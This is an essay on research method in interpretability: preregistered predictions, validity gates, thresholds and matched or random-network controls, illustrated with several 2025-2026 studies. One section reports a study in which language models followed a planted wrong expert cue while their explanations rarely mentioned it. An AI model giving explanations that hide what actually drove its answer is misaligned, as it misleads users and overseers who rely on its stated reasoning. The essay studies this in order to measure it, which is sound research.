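A precise condition is of little use if a rival explanation would also meet it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model that translates English into Spanish. The English phrase "the doctor" has no gender, but Spanish requires one, and the model chooses the masculine "el doctor". Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine choice and want to know whether the model assumes that doctors are men.

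Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then be detecting doctors, which would make the model biased, or detecting men, which would be harmless. The two readings fit these data equally well and differ only on new sentences:

| Person in the sentence | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Active | Active |
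| Female doctor | Active | Inactive |
| Male nurse | Inactive | Active |

More sentences about male doctors would not help distinguish the two readings, even with a stricter threshold. A useful failure condition for the bias claim is that the neuron is inactive for female doctors or active for male nurses. The plan should also cover the case where the neuron is active for all three groups, because then neither reading is right.

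Lee and colleagues cite a real case with the same problem. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on chat-formatted text and found a feature for refusing requests, but it did not generalise to ordinary web text, a failure that testing on more chats could not have revealed.

### Gates that a test must pass first

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, Mayner tested ways of sorting small pieces of a network's weights into mechanisms. The usual method, coactivation, groups pieces that are active on the same inputs. Mayner predicted that Fisher, which groups pieces by their effect on the output, would recover known mechanisms better.

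Beating the coactivation baseline would mean little if coactivation did not work, so Mayner declared beforehand that it must reach an AUC of at least 0.60. The AUC is the chance that a random pair of pieces from the same mechanism gets a higher similarity score than a random pair from different mechanisms, so guessing gives 0.5.

On 20 published networks, coactivation passed easily with an AUC of 0.997. Its groups scored 0.992 for agreement with the known mechanisms, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Fisher scored −0.012. The 95 per cent interval for the difference, Fisher minus coactivation, ran from −1.016 to −0.985, which refuted the prediction.

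On 27 artificial decompositions with planted mechanisms, Fisher scored 0.36 and coactivation about zero. Mayner did not count this as a win for Fisher because coactivation's AUC was only 0.474, which failed the gate. That decision is right if the claim is that Fisher beats a working alternative. The results would be some evidence that Fisher can work where coactivation fails, but that claim would need a different gate.

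In the same project, the plan for a language model with 67 million parameters required training and test text from different documents. The text collection did not record where documents began and ended, so no amount of computing could meet this requirement, and Mayner gave the original question no verdict. Under a separate protocol, committed before any test results existed, Mayner tested which grouping let researchers compress the model with the least damage. Grouping by coactivation did the least damage, but Mayner does not present this as an answer to the original question.

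A gate should check only for problems that could distort the result. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) compared two ways of presenting a theory to language models that turn it into code. One gate required all 320 samples to be valid and every run to succeed at the first attempt. In one stage, a check of some timestamp files timed out, and Panossian had to repeat three runs. The software labelled the stage INVALID although the data were complete. Panossian reported the verdict NOT_SUPPORTED anyway, which was reasonable, but sceptical readers could have objected to making that decision after the run if the verdict had been favourable.

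### Proving that the plan came first

Researchers usually freeze a plan by computing its hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. A hash shows that the published plan is the one the researcher froze, but it contains no date. Other methods add some evidence about timing:

| Method | What it proves about timing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
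| Hash in the researcher's own log | Nothing by itself | When the researcher made the entry |
| Commit in a version-control system such as git | The plan precedes later commits in the same history | The real dates, because the researcher's computer supplies them and the researcher can rewrite the history before publishing it |
| Public registry or timestamp service | The plan existed by the recorded date | Whether the researcher had already seen data |

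Panossian closed most of the remaining gap. He sealed the plan on 4 August 2026 with two outside timestamp services, then used a later number from a public random-number generator run by NIST, the US standards institute, to assign the versions of the text. Nobody could have known that assignment when he sealed the plan, so the registered data could not yet have existed, although private trial runs were still possible. An interpretability researcher could similarly use a later public random number to select the test prompts.

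A researcher may amend a frozen plan if the amendment comes before the data it governs and the old version stays on record. But an amendment often responds to earlier results, and readers need to know which ones.

### A study with three failed gates

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, fixed the thresholds, the evaluation sets and the sentence to publish for each outcome in advance. The study used a transformer with 25.7 million parameters. Each prompt contained observations from an artificial world, and the model had to predict what Y would be if somebody set X to a certain value. In some worlds, a confounder (a common cause of X and Y) made the correlation between them misleading. The model followed the correlation on new worlds of this kind, even though a probe could decode the true causal structure from its activations. Xun asked whether an intervention could make the model act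 on that structure, an effect Xun calls release.

The plan began with three gates:

| Question | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the decoded information tied to behaviour? | Measurable in at least 25 of 50 worlds | 11 of 50 |
| Are activations similar for the two types of evidence? | Similarity of at least 0.7 | 0.061 to 0.068 |
| Does the probe's signal carry over to new kinds of world? | AUC above a floor | 0.366 in the worst case |

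All three failed, and each failure led to a branch that Xun had written in advance. Together, the failures ruled out reading the answer directly from the activations, so the next stages were attempts to change the activations instead.

The first failure does not prove as much as Xun claims. The measure of release divides by the change in the model's answers when the evidence is deleted, and in 39 worlds this change was too small to divide by. Xun concludes that a readout tied to behaviour "does not exist", but the right verdict is inconclusive because release could not be measured in those worlds. In the 11 measurable worlds, interventions on the tokens that held the observations had release rates of about 80 per cent.

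In the next stage, Xun screened 608 worlds, found 48 eligible, and copied in activations from runs in which the model did not follow the misleading correlation. At the best site, this restored 89 per cent of the effect on average, which passed the 50 per cent threshold. The result supports the claim about location, but only for the 8 per cent of worlds that were eligible.

Xun then tested a method that did not need those activations. A detector triggered the intervention, which added a fixed direction to the residual stream. To meet the main criterion, the model's constant pull towards the misleading answer had to fall to 0.08 or less, but it stayed at 0.382. The conclusion written in advance for this result was that the method had not achieved release. In the log, Xun at first attributed the failure to an injection that disturbed the model without helping it.

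That explanation was wrong. The detector had not triggered once in 2,400 attempts on the worlds that needed the intervention, so there had been no injection. Xun found this in the detailed records and corrected the log. One criterion required the model's responsiveness to the true effect to stay stable, and it passed because the change was exactly zero without an injection. A gate requiring the intervention to take place in most target cases would have made the verdict on the direction inconclusive.

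Before collecting more data, Xun registered an amendment that removed the detector and always added a direction, computed separately for each prompt. It listed three main outcomes:

- If the pull fell far enough, only the detector had been at fault.
- If it did not fall far enough at either of two strengths, directions of this kind were insufficient.
- If the result lay in between, the plan had a separate intermediate label.

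The pull fell from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, so the second outcome applied. Under the plan, this outcome also cancelled a follow-up experiment, and Xun did not run it.

The pull fell by 0.071 over the first half of the dose and by another 0.047 over the second, so the numbers don't show the plateau Xun describes. Xun tested nothing stronger, though a higher dose might have done too much damage, because the model's responsiveness to the true effect was also falling. The pre-written conclusion for this outcome declares such directions "bounded as a whole". Writing a conclusion in advance keeps an author from adjusting it to the results, but this one is still too broad, because the data refute only the claim that these directions reach the bar at the two strengths tested.

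The evidence for the timing is a set of hashes in Xun's own log, so readers have to take the author's word for it.

### A study with six predictions for each model

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar, 2026) registered predictions for five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. When these models calculate determinants or integrals, they sometimes get one plus or minus sign wrong and then carry out the remaining steps correctly. The study tested the common assumption that researchers who know which layers write the sign can change it by intervening on those layers.

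Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and set the bars, and kept 2,253 new cases for the tests. Before running the new cases on a model, they committed its plan, the data files and the chosen layers to a git repository. The six predictions were, in outline:

1. The model's preference for the sign it writes peaks in late layers.
2. The chosen layers push towards that sign.
3. A single direction separates minus from plus.
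4. Removing that direction, or the layers' contributions, weakens the preference.
5. The same signal affects correct answers in a specified way.
6. Subtracting the direction flips wrong signs, while a random direction of the same size does not.

For Phi-4, the plan predicted that interventions would largely fail. The table gives the scores, with the flip rates on determinants for the sixth prediction:

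| Model | Confirmed | Near miss | Miss | Bar for flips | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 4 | 0 | At least 5% | 27.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 | 1 | 0 | At least 20% | 57.5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 | 0 | 0 | At most 10% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | 0 | 0 | None | 43.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 | 0 | 1 | None | 24.0% |

Phi-4 is the most important case. In 97 per cent of its determinant errors with a clear preference, the preference peaked in the last quarter of the network, yet steering flipped almost none of the signs. This one model is enough to refute the general assumption, at least for this intervention at the planned doses. At four times the highest planned dose, subtracting the direction at a single layer did flip 12 of 57 errors.

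The overall score, 23 of 29 predictions confirmed, is less informative. It excludes Gemma's fifth prediction, because Agarwal and colleagues withdrew its bar on the day they froze the plan, before any measurement. It includes Llama's sixth prediction, which they label exploratory because they added the steering test after the freeze. Without that prediction, the score is 22 of 28. The total also combines different kinds of predictions, because they vary between models. Phi-4's third prediction, for example, concerns ablating layers rather than separating minus from plus.

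Similar results also got different labels. On the first prediction, Mistral and Phi-4 both passed for determinants and narrowly missed for integrals. Mistral's result counted as a near miss, but Phi-4's counted as a confirmation under a pooling rule in Phi-4's frozen plan. On the third prediction, Gemma and Qwen both showed the reverse of the predicted order at their main layers, but Gemma's result counted as a near miss and Qwen's as a miss.

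The Gemma result has a more serious problem, because the main text and the appendix disagree about which layers were frozen. According to the main text, the choice of layers 58 and 60 was frozen on the first batch of data. According to the appendix, the frozen layers were 55 and 58, and the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. The 18 flips behind Gemma's only confirmed prediction match the count from steering at layers 58 and 60. If the appendix is right, Agarwal and colleagues confirmed that prediction at layers they identified using the held-out data. The frozen files are in a public repository, so readers can check which account is correct.

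### Where the bar comes from

A researcher can set a threshold in advance without having a good reason for it. One way to justify a threshold is by what would matter in practice. Someone who wants to use steering to correct sign errors would not care about a method that corrects only 5 per cent of them, so the threshold for that purpose should be much higher.

A threshold can also come from a control distribution, the results of interventions that should have no effect. In Agarwal and colleagues' main steering comparison, random directions flipped 1 of 923 signs. A flip rate of 5 per cent is therefore far more than general disruption would produce, although it may still be too small to be useful.

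The third option is to measure a case where the effect is known to exist. Xun had such a reference for the similarity gate but set the bar at 0.7, well above the average similarity of 0.431 for activations from the same family of worlds, which ought to count as similar. The high bar made no difference here because the measured values, below 0.07, were also below the reference interval of 0.144 to 0.998. But a result of 0.45 would have counted as dissimilar, even though the two sets of activations would have been as alike as a typical matching pair.

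Unexplained thresholds also make results hard to compare. Agarwal and colleagues required at least 5 per cent of signs to flip in Gemma and at most 10 per cent in Phi-4. A rate of 7 per cent would have counted as evidence that steering can change Gemma, but also as evidence that it cannot change Phi-4. For the first prediction, Gemma's preference had to peak at least 90 per cent of the way through the network, compared with about 76 per cent for the other four models. Only 43 per cent of Gemma's determinant errors peaked that late, short of the required 50 per cent. With a cut-off of 75 per cent, and counting only errors with a clear preference, the figure was 72 per cent, so much of the near miss comes from the stricter cut-off.

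Even a well-chosen threshold needs the interval rule. Qwen met the first prediction's threshold of 60 per cent because 90 of 147 errors, or 61.2 per cent, peaked late enough. But the 95 per cent interval runs from about 53 to 69 per cent, so the data cannot show whether the true rate is above or below 60 per cent.

### When every criterion must pass

Researchers who want to be strict may require a claim to pass many criteria at once. If the claim is true, each criterion passes with probability p, and the k criteria are independent, then the chance that all of them pass is p^k:

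| Number of criteria | Each passes 90% of the time | Each passes 95% of the time | Each passes 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 27 | 6% | 25% | 76% |
| 108 | Below 0.01% | 0.4% | 34% |

The bottom row shows Panossian's rule, which required all 27 criteria to pass in two analyses for each of two hypotheses, making 108 checks. If the checks were independent, each would need to pass 99.9 per cent of the time for a true theory to have a 90 per cent chance of support. Criteria that use the same data tend to pass or fail together, which raises the chance of support, but that chance can't exceed the chance of passing the hardest check.

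The theory in that trial failed by a wide margin. Only 19 of the 108 checks passed, and one of the two main measures stayed between 0.469 and 0.523, around chance level, when it needed to reach 0.80.

When a claim must pass every criterion to count as supported, "supported" is a strong verdict, but failing to get it is very weak evidence that the claim is false. Refutation therefore needs its own condition, such as an interval entirely below the margin. A researcher can instead let one main criterion decide the verdict and use the others as validity gates or to define the scope. If all the criteria are necessary, the researcher should simulate the complete rule before freezing it, using the smallest effect the study needs to detect, and increase the sample until true claims usually pass.

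### Objections to preregistration

Horton and colleagues, who use language models to simulate people in economic experiments, wrote in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions and report the one that worked. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for an earlier number to pull an estimate towards it, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and analysis choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect.

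Interpretability has the same problem, since a researcher can quickly ablate every head in GPT-2 small in several ways and publish the most striking result. Other people can also easily repeat the test on new prompts, which would expose a head that came out on top by luck. But they would use the same metric, so they would not discover that the researcher chose it because it favoured the claim. Similarly, Vaccaro argues that publishing the code is not enough, because it lets others reproduce the final analysis but does not reveal the alternatives the researcher tried.

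Researchers can also cheat by exploring first and registering only the version that worked. Vaccaro would make them disclose their pilot tests, creating a record that could later expose a lie. This still depends heavily on honesty, because a timestamp can't show what somebody ran in private. Drawing the test data after the freeze protects better, because the researcher cannot have searched prompts that nobody had selected yet.

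The last worry is that registration discourages exploration, which has produced many of the field's discoveries. Vaccaro accepts that this matters but points out that researchers can still explore if they label the results as exploratory. Agarwal and colleagues did this when they explained Phi-4's resistance. Their explanation is that about 15 layers write the sign and that the preference for it is unusually strong, which is a good hypothesis for a new test.

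Pinto's results show why a pattern found in existing data needs a test on new data. Pinto studied how the dose needed for steering changes when a model works as an agent instead of chatting, and found a measure that ranked the changes perfectly in four model families, and later in five. Pinto then registered a prediction that a new model, Gemma-3-12B, would need a higher dose as an agent. It needed a lower one, the interval for the change clearly excluded zero, and Pinto published the prediction as refuted.

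## Controls that a supporting result must beat

A prediction can come true on new data for the wrong reason. In the clear data set, removing head N cost the model 20 points of accuracy, which supported the claim that the removal does damage. But suppose that removing another head from the same layer costs 18 points on the same 400 prompts. Most of the damage then has nothing to do with what distinguishes head N from its neighbour. The effect to test is the excess over that control:

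specificity = effect(tested) − effect(control)

The interval rule also applies to this difference. If, out of 400 prompts, the model fails 54 only without head N and 46 only without the neighbouring control head, the specificity is (54 − 46)/400, or 2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −3 to 7. With a margin of 5 points, the verdict on the claim that head N matters more than the control head is inconclusive.

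What the excess means depends on the control. A matched control shares the tested intervention's incidental properties, such as its size and its place in the network, but lacks the property that the claim is about. Each of these controls tests a different alternative explanation:

| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| Random components | Removing anything does this much damage |
| Components of the same kind in the same layers | Removing anything from these layers does |
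| Random direction with similar geometry | Any change of this size has this effect |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels |
| The same analysis of a randomised network | The method finds such results even in untrained networks |

### Matching the place, the size and the procedure

Random components are a weak control when the tested components come from an influential layer. When Quirke searched Qwen2.5-7B for heads specific to comparing numbers, four of the five heads he selected were in the first layer, whose output feeds every later one. Removing them badly damaged comparisons, but also other tasks. This set could have looked special next to heads drawn from the whole network, but not next to other heads from the first layer.

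The simplest control for a direction is a random direction of the same length. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions caused no systematic change in how often models declined to answer, although this check used a single run. Random directions can have an effect, however. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards or away from social events in stories, and a random direction lowered the score for such events by 6.6 points at one of the higher steering strengths. The learned directions changed the score by about +17 and −24 points compared with no steering, and by about +24 and −18 points compared with the random direction.

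A single random direction may also be unusual, so some studies use several. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, and its main standardised effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 across them. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) used 32 random controls for each real intervention and rejected any comparison in which the control and the real intervention differed in length, even in the last stored digit. It also included four interventions that should change nothing, such as replacing an activation with itself, to catch faults in the code.

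Erasing a direction removes whatever part of the activation lies along it, and activations vary far more along some directions than others, so erasing two directions of equal length can still change the activations by very different amounts. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned directions accounted for 1.6 to 4.8 per cent of the variance, while random directions averaged less than 0.3 per cent. Erasing a random direction therefore removes very little, which makes this control easy to beat. A covariance-matched control is harder to beat because the researcher draws it from a distribution with the same spread as the real activations.

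A fitted direction has another advantage over a random one, because the fitting procedure can pick up strong patterns in the activations even if the labels are meaningless. Researchers test for this by scrambling the labels, repeating the fit and intervening on the new direction. In the study of states of mind, erasing a direction fitted to scrambled labels left a probe's performance largely unchanged, while erasing the real direction ruined it. The same kind of control gave a very different result in Eftekharizadeh's experiments.

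### A cue that explanations rarely mention

Eftekharizadeh asked whether a model, when explaining its answer, uses the information that caused it. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question preceded by the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the share of X answers by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B. The models' explanations attributed the answer to the cue in only 1.75, 0.43 and 6.43 per cent of cases, respectively.

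The model may omit the cue because it invents a justification from the answer alone, or it may use the cue without mentioning it. To distinguish these possibilities, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed at X and compared prompts in which the expert named X with prompts in which the expert named another wrong option, X′. In the transport and recoverability tests, the score was how much the intervention changed the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation. A score of 1 means that the intervention had as much effect as changing the cue.

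Attribution is a search for a few components that account for most of an effect. While Qwen3-1.7B was processing the request for an explanation, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. To pass the validity gate, this ratio had to be at least 2 on separate questions, and the average effect had to be at least twice its spread. On those questions, the ratio fell to 1.85 and the average effect was only 0.57 times its spread. The result is inconclusive because a ratio of 1.85 does not show whether a few components matter most.

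The method had worked on the answer itself in an earlier experiment with a different cue, where 24 of 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the effect, 2.85 times as much as the control. But when Eftekharizadeh scored the same effect over the whole text instead of at one position, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104 per cent of the effect. The method can therefore miss a real pathway because of how the researcher scores the effect.

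To test transport, Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it, and the score was 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue. Activations from a run in which the expert named X′ scored 0.189. If Δ(X) and Δ(X′) are the two scores, then

generic part = (Δ(X′) + Δ(X))/2

cue-specific part = (Δ(X′) − Δ(X))/2

The generic part was about 0.19 and the cue-specific part was about −0.003, so almost none of the effect depended on the cue. This happened because a misalignment had put activations from the cue's words onto other words.

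Eftekharizadeh then repeated the test with a neutral sentence of the same length, to match the positions. The cue-specific part was −0.0009 (interval −0.020 to 0.011), which rules out anything much above 2 per cent of the effect of changing the cue. In the main text, Eftekharizadeh calls the generic part "clearly nonzero" after this correction, but the appendix gives it as −0.0051 (interval −0.050 to 0.035), so the corrected patch had no clear effect of either kind. Only a sham cue, which named an option that did not exist, had a clear generic effect, at −0.053.

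### The scrambled-label control

The main experiment tested recoverability, which means fitting a direction that predicts the cue and then intervening on it. Eftekharizadeh treated each activation h as the sum of a part α that depends on the question i and a part β that depends on the option c named by the cue:

h = α(i) + β(c) + noise

Subtracting the activations for the same question with two different cues cancels the shared term α and leaves the difference between the cue terms, β(X′) − β(X), plus noise. Eftekharizadeh estimated the β values from four-fifths of the questions and used their differences as directions for the remaining fifth. The predicted differences had an R-squared of 0.94 to 0.97 there, where 1 is a perfect prediction, so the cue was easy to decode.

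To test whether the explanation used it, Eftekharizadeh either erased the part of the activation along the direction or replaced it with its value from the X′ prompt. Both interventions were repeated with a covariance-matched random direction and with a direction fitted to scrambled option labels. A result passed only if it met three conditions, all fixed in advance:

- the interval for the cue direction's effect excluded zero
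- the control's effect was less than half of the cue direction's, even at the upper end of the interval for that ratio
- the interval for the control's effect lay within 0.10 of zero

The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of changing the cue, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Erasing the cue direction | Replacing along it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00 (−0.29 to 0.30) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) | No clear effect |
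| Qwen3-8B | −0.001 (−0.015 to 0.013) | 0.012 (0.001 to 0.022) | A clear but negligible effect that fails the criterion |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) | Scrambled labels reproduce most of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.01) | 0.047 (0.020 to 0.075) | Replacing passes |

Results from Llama-3.2-3B show why the choice of control matters. The model's cue direction had an R-squared of 0.95, and erasing it had the largest effect of any cue direction in the study. This effect was also larger than that of erasing the random direction in all three repetitions of the controls. But erasing the scrambled-label directions reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, with edits of similar size. A researcher who had used only the random direction as a control would probably have reported an effect specific to the cue.

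The result failed because most of the effect was generic, but the data still suggest that a small part is specific to the cue. The difference between the cue direction's effect and the scrambled direction's favored the cue direction in two of the three repetitions, and in the third its interval included zero. The cue-specific part is about a thousandth of the effect of changing the cue.

Eftekharizadeh also notes that the scrambled-label control is not a perfect match, because scrambling gave the fit three to four times as many distinct pairs of options as the real labels did. The comparison is a demanding test, but it does not isolate the effect of the cue's identity.

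### A pass with unequal edits

Eftekharizadeh tested Llama-3.2-1B after the other three models, under the same rules. The cue affected its answers much less, raising the share of X answers by 29.7 percentage points, though it was about as decodable as in the larger Llama model. Replacing the component along the cue direction met every condition and beat both controls in all three repetitions. The scrambled-label directions reproduced 16 to 23 per cent of the effect.

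The controls were easier to beat, though, because they changed the activations much less than the real edit did. The typical edit along a scrambled-label direction was 36 to 39 per cent as large as the edit along the cue direction, and the typical edit along the random direction was about 8 per cent as large. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, a scrambled-label edit as large as the real one would have reproduced roughly 40 to 65 per cent of the effect. That range includes the limit of one half, so the result might not have passed if the edits had been the same size.

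Another reason for doubt applies to all four models. When the expert names X′ instead of X, the expert also stops agreeing with the answer that the model has to explain, so the intervention may affect how the model handles disagreement rather than its record of which option the expert named. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass with both problems and leaves the rule unchanged. This is right, because changing the rule after an unexpected pass would be no better than changing it to rescue a failure.

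A result for the same model also shows why a separate test set is useful. On a preliminary set of questions, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.18 per cent, with an interval that excluded zero, and neither control had a clear effect. On the test set, the estimated effect was −0.06 per cent, with an interval that included zero.

### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

A control edit of the same size is not enough when the researcher transplants a head's whole activation, because the activation contains much more than the variable of interest. Quirke found this with clock arithmetic in Qwen, where the transplant meant to carry "add" turned out to carry general context. This was part of a wider stress test on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparison, properties of digits, dates, and times.

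Quirke first looked for heads whose removal damaged one task more than the others, and then tried to decode the task from their activations. He next removed each head and restored its activation in the same prompt, to see whether this repaired the damage. Finally, he moved the activation into a prompt that asked for a different operation. If the head carries the operation, the answer should change accordingly, and by more than in these controls:

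- Same computation: both prompts ask for the same operation in different contexts.
- Same answer: the prompts ask for different operations but have the same answer.
- Same prompt: the prompt receives its own activation back, which should change nothing.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. His main table lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the removal, decoding and restoration tests at the prompt tokens, but all eight failed the transfer test. In three cases the transplant moved scores broadly without specifically switching the operation, and in the other five it either barely raised the intended answer's score or lowered it. The eight failures are not independent, because two of the cases are sets of five heads that include a head listed separately.

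Quirke found a part of another Qwen head that seemed to represent ordered choices, such as largest or smallest. Same-answer controls weakened the evidence that this part has a causal role. Injecting it raised the log-probability of the intended answer by 0.222, and larger doses had larger effects, but the controls moved the scores by a similar amount. The strongest dose also changed none of the answers on ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided.

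A selective result can also disappear when the researcher changes the metric. The heads that Quirke selected for arithmetic in Qwen passed the first screen, which used log-probabilities. On a larger set of arithmetic prompts, ablating them reduced the share of exactly correct answers by 9.2 points, but it also lowered scores on other tasks by up to 10 points.

The transfer failures are informative only if the test can detect a successful transfer. Quirke's positive controls only partly show that it can. In Qwen, he injected a direction known to carry a task into prompts that did not specify the task, and the success rate rose from 27 to 80 per cent. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task.

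Quirke also trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, an intervention made the model follow the transplanted operation 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest random control. The other two runs did not form a compact representation that he could move. Neither positive control involved an attention head in a full-sized model overriding an explicit instruction, as the eight cases required. The claim that these heads carry a portable operation is therefore not established, but he has not refuted it.

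### Explanations found in random networks

All the controls so far use the trained model. A more basic control tests whether the method finds the same thing in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

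Méloux and colleagues collect similar results from earlier interpretability studies, which used probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and maps of the most important inputs and found plausible explanations in networks with random weights. Probes can succeed on these networks because random weights mix up the input without necessarily destroying the information in it. If the words in a film review reveal whether it is positive, the network's activations may too.

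A fairer test compares the trained network with randomised copies instead of with guessing. If B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 copies, so the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, the trained network has to beat every copy. They applied the test to three probing results:

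| Model | What the probe predicts | Result against randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Whether a film review is positive | No layer significantly better |
| BERT | Parts of speech | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Pythia-160M | Latitude and longitude of places | Final layers significantly better |

Every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, so all of them would have passed an ordinary test. But the new test does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because one lucky copy out of 20 is enough to make a layer fail, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. Testing more copies would give a clearer answer.

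Méloux and colleagues call comparison with random networks "a very low bar". Beating them shows that training contributed to the result, but the explanation could still be wrong. The deeper problem, they argue, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. For example, if two pathways can each produce a behaviour alone, two circuits that each contain only one of the pathways may both pass the test, and comparing them with a random network can't show which to prefer.

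*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much can remain unproven after a method rejects every control. It labelled sparse-autoencoder features in two Pythia models by the word most over-represented when they were active. The labelling test rejected all 16 meaningless features, including random directions and scrambled features. The study then removed each of the most strongly labelled features to see whether the model became worse at predicting its labelled word in particular. This happened for 45 per cent of the features that could be evaluated, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features with similar activity.

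The labelling test beat its controls every time, so the labels carry information, but more than half of them lacked causal support. Some of those labels may still be right, because the removal test can miss causal effects if it isn't sensitive enough.

### When a control is too strict

A control can also share part of the mechanism under test. Subtracting the control's effect then removes part of the real effect, so a true claim may fail the test. *Binding-Motivated Contextuality* (2026), a paper on perception and judgment, warns that such a control "over-adjusts and manufactures a null".

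Méloux and colleagues compared Pythia with copies in which they randomised the transformer blocks but kept the trained embeddings. Those embeddings already contain some information about where places are, so the copies keep part of what Pythia learned. This makes the control too strict for the claim that Pythia has learned geography, but right for the claim that the later layers add to the information in the embeddings.

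The scrambled-label control in Eftekharizadeh's study may be too strict as well. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels but fitted the direction to the same activation differences, all of which came from changing the cue. The scrambled direction is therefore a mixture of real cue differences and may still carry information about the cue. Its sign may be wrong, but erasing a direction also erases its opposite, so the sign doesn't matter. Some of the 61 to 76 per cent could be a real effect of the cue.

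Steering should be less vulnerable to this. Adding a direction with the wrong sign pushes the model the wrong way, so the leftover effects tend to cancel out over many cases. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested steering on four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Learned directions did substantially better than random directions of the same length, scrambled-label directions, and directions matched for their effect on unrelated outputs. A steering result can therefore beat a scrambled-label control when the effect is large and specific.

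Quirke's same-computation control faces a similar objection. If the head carries the instruction "add", a transplant from another addition prompt would carry it too, and might raise the right answer's score by strengthening that instruction. But then accuracy should have improved, and it fell from 62.5 to 50 per cent. The transplant also raised the scores of implausible answers, which fits Quirke's reading that it carried general context.

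The best way to test whether a control is too strict is to try it on a case with a known answer. Eftekharizadeh's cue clearly affects the model's choice of option, so the same erasure could be tested on that choice. If erasing the scrambled-label direction again reproduced most of the effect, the control would be removing part of the real mechanism. Measuring the angle between the real and scrambled directions would also show how much they overlap.

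Until someone does this, the two controls give a rough range for the specific effect, because the excess over a control that is too easy overstates it and the excess over one that is too strict understates it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average excess over the random direction was about 0.35 per cent of the effect of changing the cue, and the average excess over scrambled labels was about 0.10 per cent. Both figures are far too small to support the claim that erasing this direction removes a large part of the cue's influence, so the dispute matters for whether any specific effect exists but not for that claim.

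## What removing a component can show

Comparing an ablation with a control is useful only if both removed what the researcher meant to remove. The researcher must choose where in the network to intervene, what value to substitute, how to measure the damage, and what to compare it with. A mistake in any of these choices can make a component look more or less important than it is. Even a faultless ablation can mislead, because other components may compensate for the loss.

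### Removing the right thing

Huang's audit of head ablations in GPT-2 small began with a fault in existing code. Each of the 12 heads in a layer computes 64 numbers per token. The layer joins these into one list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. If z₁ to z₁₂ are the heads' numbers and W₁ to W₁₂ are the matching parts of the matrix, then

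layer output = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

Setting z₁ to zero deletes only the first head's term. The code that Huang audited intervened one step later, setting 64 of the 768 numbers in the layer's output to zero as if they still belonged to one head. But each of those numbers is a sum over all 12 heads, so the code deleted part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's contribution in place.

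Huang ran the faulty and the corrected ablation on a copying task. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two methods correlated at only 0.057, and the two lists of the five heads whose removal did the most damage shared no heads. Two random lists of five would also share no heads about 84 per cent of the time, so the faulty code was no better than chance at finding the right heads. In DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again shared no heads.

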